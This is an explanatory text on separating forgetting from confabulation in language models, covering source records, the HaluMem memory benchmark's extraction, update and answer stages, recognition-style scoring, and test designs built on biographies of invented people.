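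Suppose a model did have an entry for every fact it learned, with the source and date. Before giving someone's birthday, it could look for the entry and decline if there was none. This would prevent many invented birthdays, but not errors that come from false entries. The rule would also be too strict for facts the model can work out. If a model has an entry for a person's birth in Lyon, it should be able to say that the person was born in France, even without an entry for the country.

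A record of sources would help less with storage, because the record itself has to be stored. In the weights, it would be another set of facts subject to the same interference. Outside them, it would be an external memory, and the weights would still have learned nothing. If the record included the old training text, though, replaying that text could help protect old facts during new training. The record would therefore make both forgetting and confabulation easier to fix, but it would not be enough to fix either by itself.

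### False entries in external memories

Many external memories save each note with extra information such as its date, so they give some idea of how well such a record would work. They still fill up with errors. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to find where these errors start. It contains long simulated conversations between users and an assistant, covering 10–20 years of each user's life, with about 15,000 facts that a memory system should save and 3,467 questions.

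Most earlier benchmarks check only the final answer. If a system gives a user's job title as Lead Research Scientist instead of Senior Researcher, the final answer doesn't reveal whether the system saved the wrong title, failed to update an old one, or had the right note and didn't use it. HaluMem checks saving, updating and answering separately, after every session.

| Stage | What the test checks | Example of an error |
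|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Whether the saved notes are true and complete | A user says she has come to love parrots after disliking them, and the system saves "Dislikes parrots" |
| Update | Whether a change replaces the old note | A user corrects the assistant and says her health is now poor, but the system records a change to "Good" |
| Answer | Whether the reply matches the facts | The system gives the wrong job title |

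Chen and colleagues found that existing systems tend to produce and accumulate errors during extraction and updating, and that these errors carry over into the answers. A model that accurately recalls a false note looks as if it is confabulating.

Another of their examples shows how a memory system can store a confabulation. A user's friends are Linda and Joseph, but the assistant refers to them as Linda and Mark, and the memory system saves Mark. The assistant's mistake is now a note about the user, possibly with an accurate date. A record of the source would expose the error only if it showed that the assistant, not the user, supplied the name.

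The benchmark also mixes the two failures by counting a fact that a system failed to save as a "hallucination", although this is a storage failure. Saving a false fact is closer to confabulation. The extraction test distinguishes them by giving separate scores for accuracy (whether the saved notes are true) and coverage (whether the system saved everything it should have).

### Questions that test both at once

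Suppose a user asks a model with no memory of past sessions what they discussed yesterday. The model might reply that it has no record of the conversation, or it might describe a made-up discussion of vacation plans. Both replies would fail a test of whether the model remembers the conversation, but only the second is a confabulation.

Hendrycks and colleagues score the two abilities separately, but some of their storage items depend on both. The word-list item counts false recalls, so a model that guesses can score lower than one that has forgotten just as much but doesn't guess. Another item asks for the "what, where, when, and how" of an earlier experience, which comes closest to testing for a record of the source. A model could remember the event but make up the date, and the tester would have to decide how to score that. An item that pairs names with faces has a similar problem if it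 includes faces the model has never seen, because the right answer for those is "not seen before."

Psychologists who study recognition deal with this by mixing old and new items and comparing the answers:

memory = share of old items called old − share of new items called old

| Model | Old items called old | New items called old | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses "old" freely | 90% | 90% | 0 |
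| Rarely says "old" | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Stores the items | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

In this made-up example, the first two models have stored nothing, but the first wrongly identifies new items as old nine times as often. A test with only old items would give the first and third models the same score.

Questions about recent events cause a different confusion. The general-knowledge part of Hendrycks and colleagues' framework includes asking who is president of the United States. A model whose training ended before a change of president may name the previous one, accurately recalling a fact that is no longer true. A model that gives details of a flood that happened after its training ended has invented them. A grader who sees only a wrong answer might count both as hallucinations, although both models also lack the current fact because they cannot store new ones.

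### Conditions that would separate the failures

To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know what the model learned and when. That is hardly possible with a commercial model trained on trillions of words, but it is practical when the facts are about invented people. A researcher could teach a model some of their biographies, check which facts it can state, train it on other invented people, and then ask about the first group again. The researcher could also leave some biographies out of training, so that the model certainly never learned those facts.

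These cases can overlap, since a model may both lack a fact and invent an answer. An overwritten fact may also survive in the weights, as it did in Palit and colleagues' experiments, so the table separates that case from erasure. The retraining test should use other old facts, because retraining on the missing one would teach it again.

| Case | Test condition | Result that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
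| Absent | Give the opening of the biography, both before and after training on other people | The model never completes the fact |
| Inaccessible | Give the same opening, then ask a plain question without it | The model completes the text but cannot answer the question |
| Overwritten but still in the weights | Ask before and after training on other people, then retrain briefly on other old facts and ask again | Right, then wrong, then right again |
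| Overwritten and erased | The same, and also give the opening of the biography | Right, then wrong, and still wrong after retraining, even with the opening |
| Invented | Ask several times about a person who appears in no biography, and allow "I don't know" | The model gives a specific answer, perhaps a different one each time |
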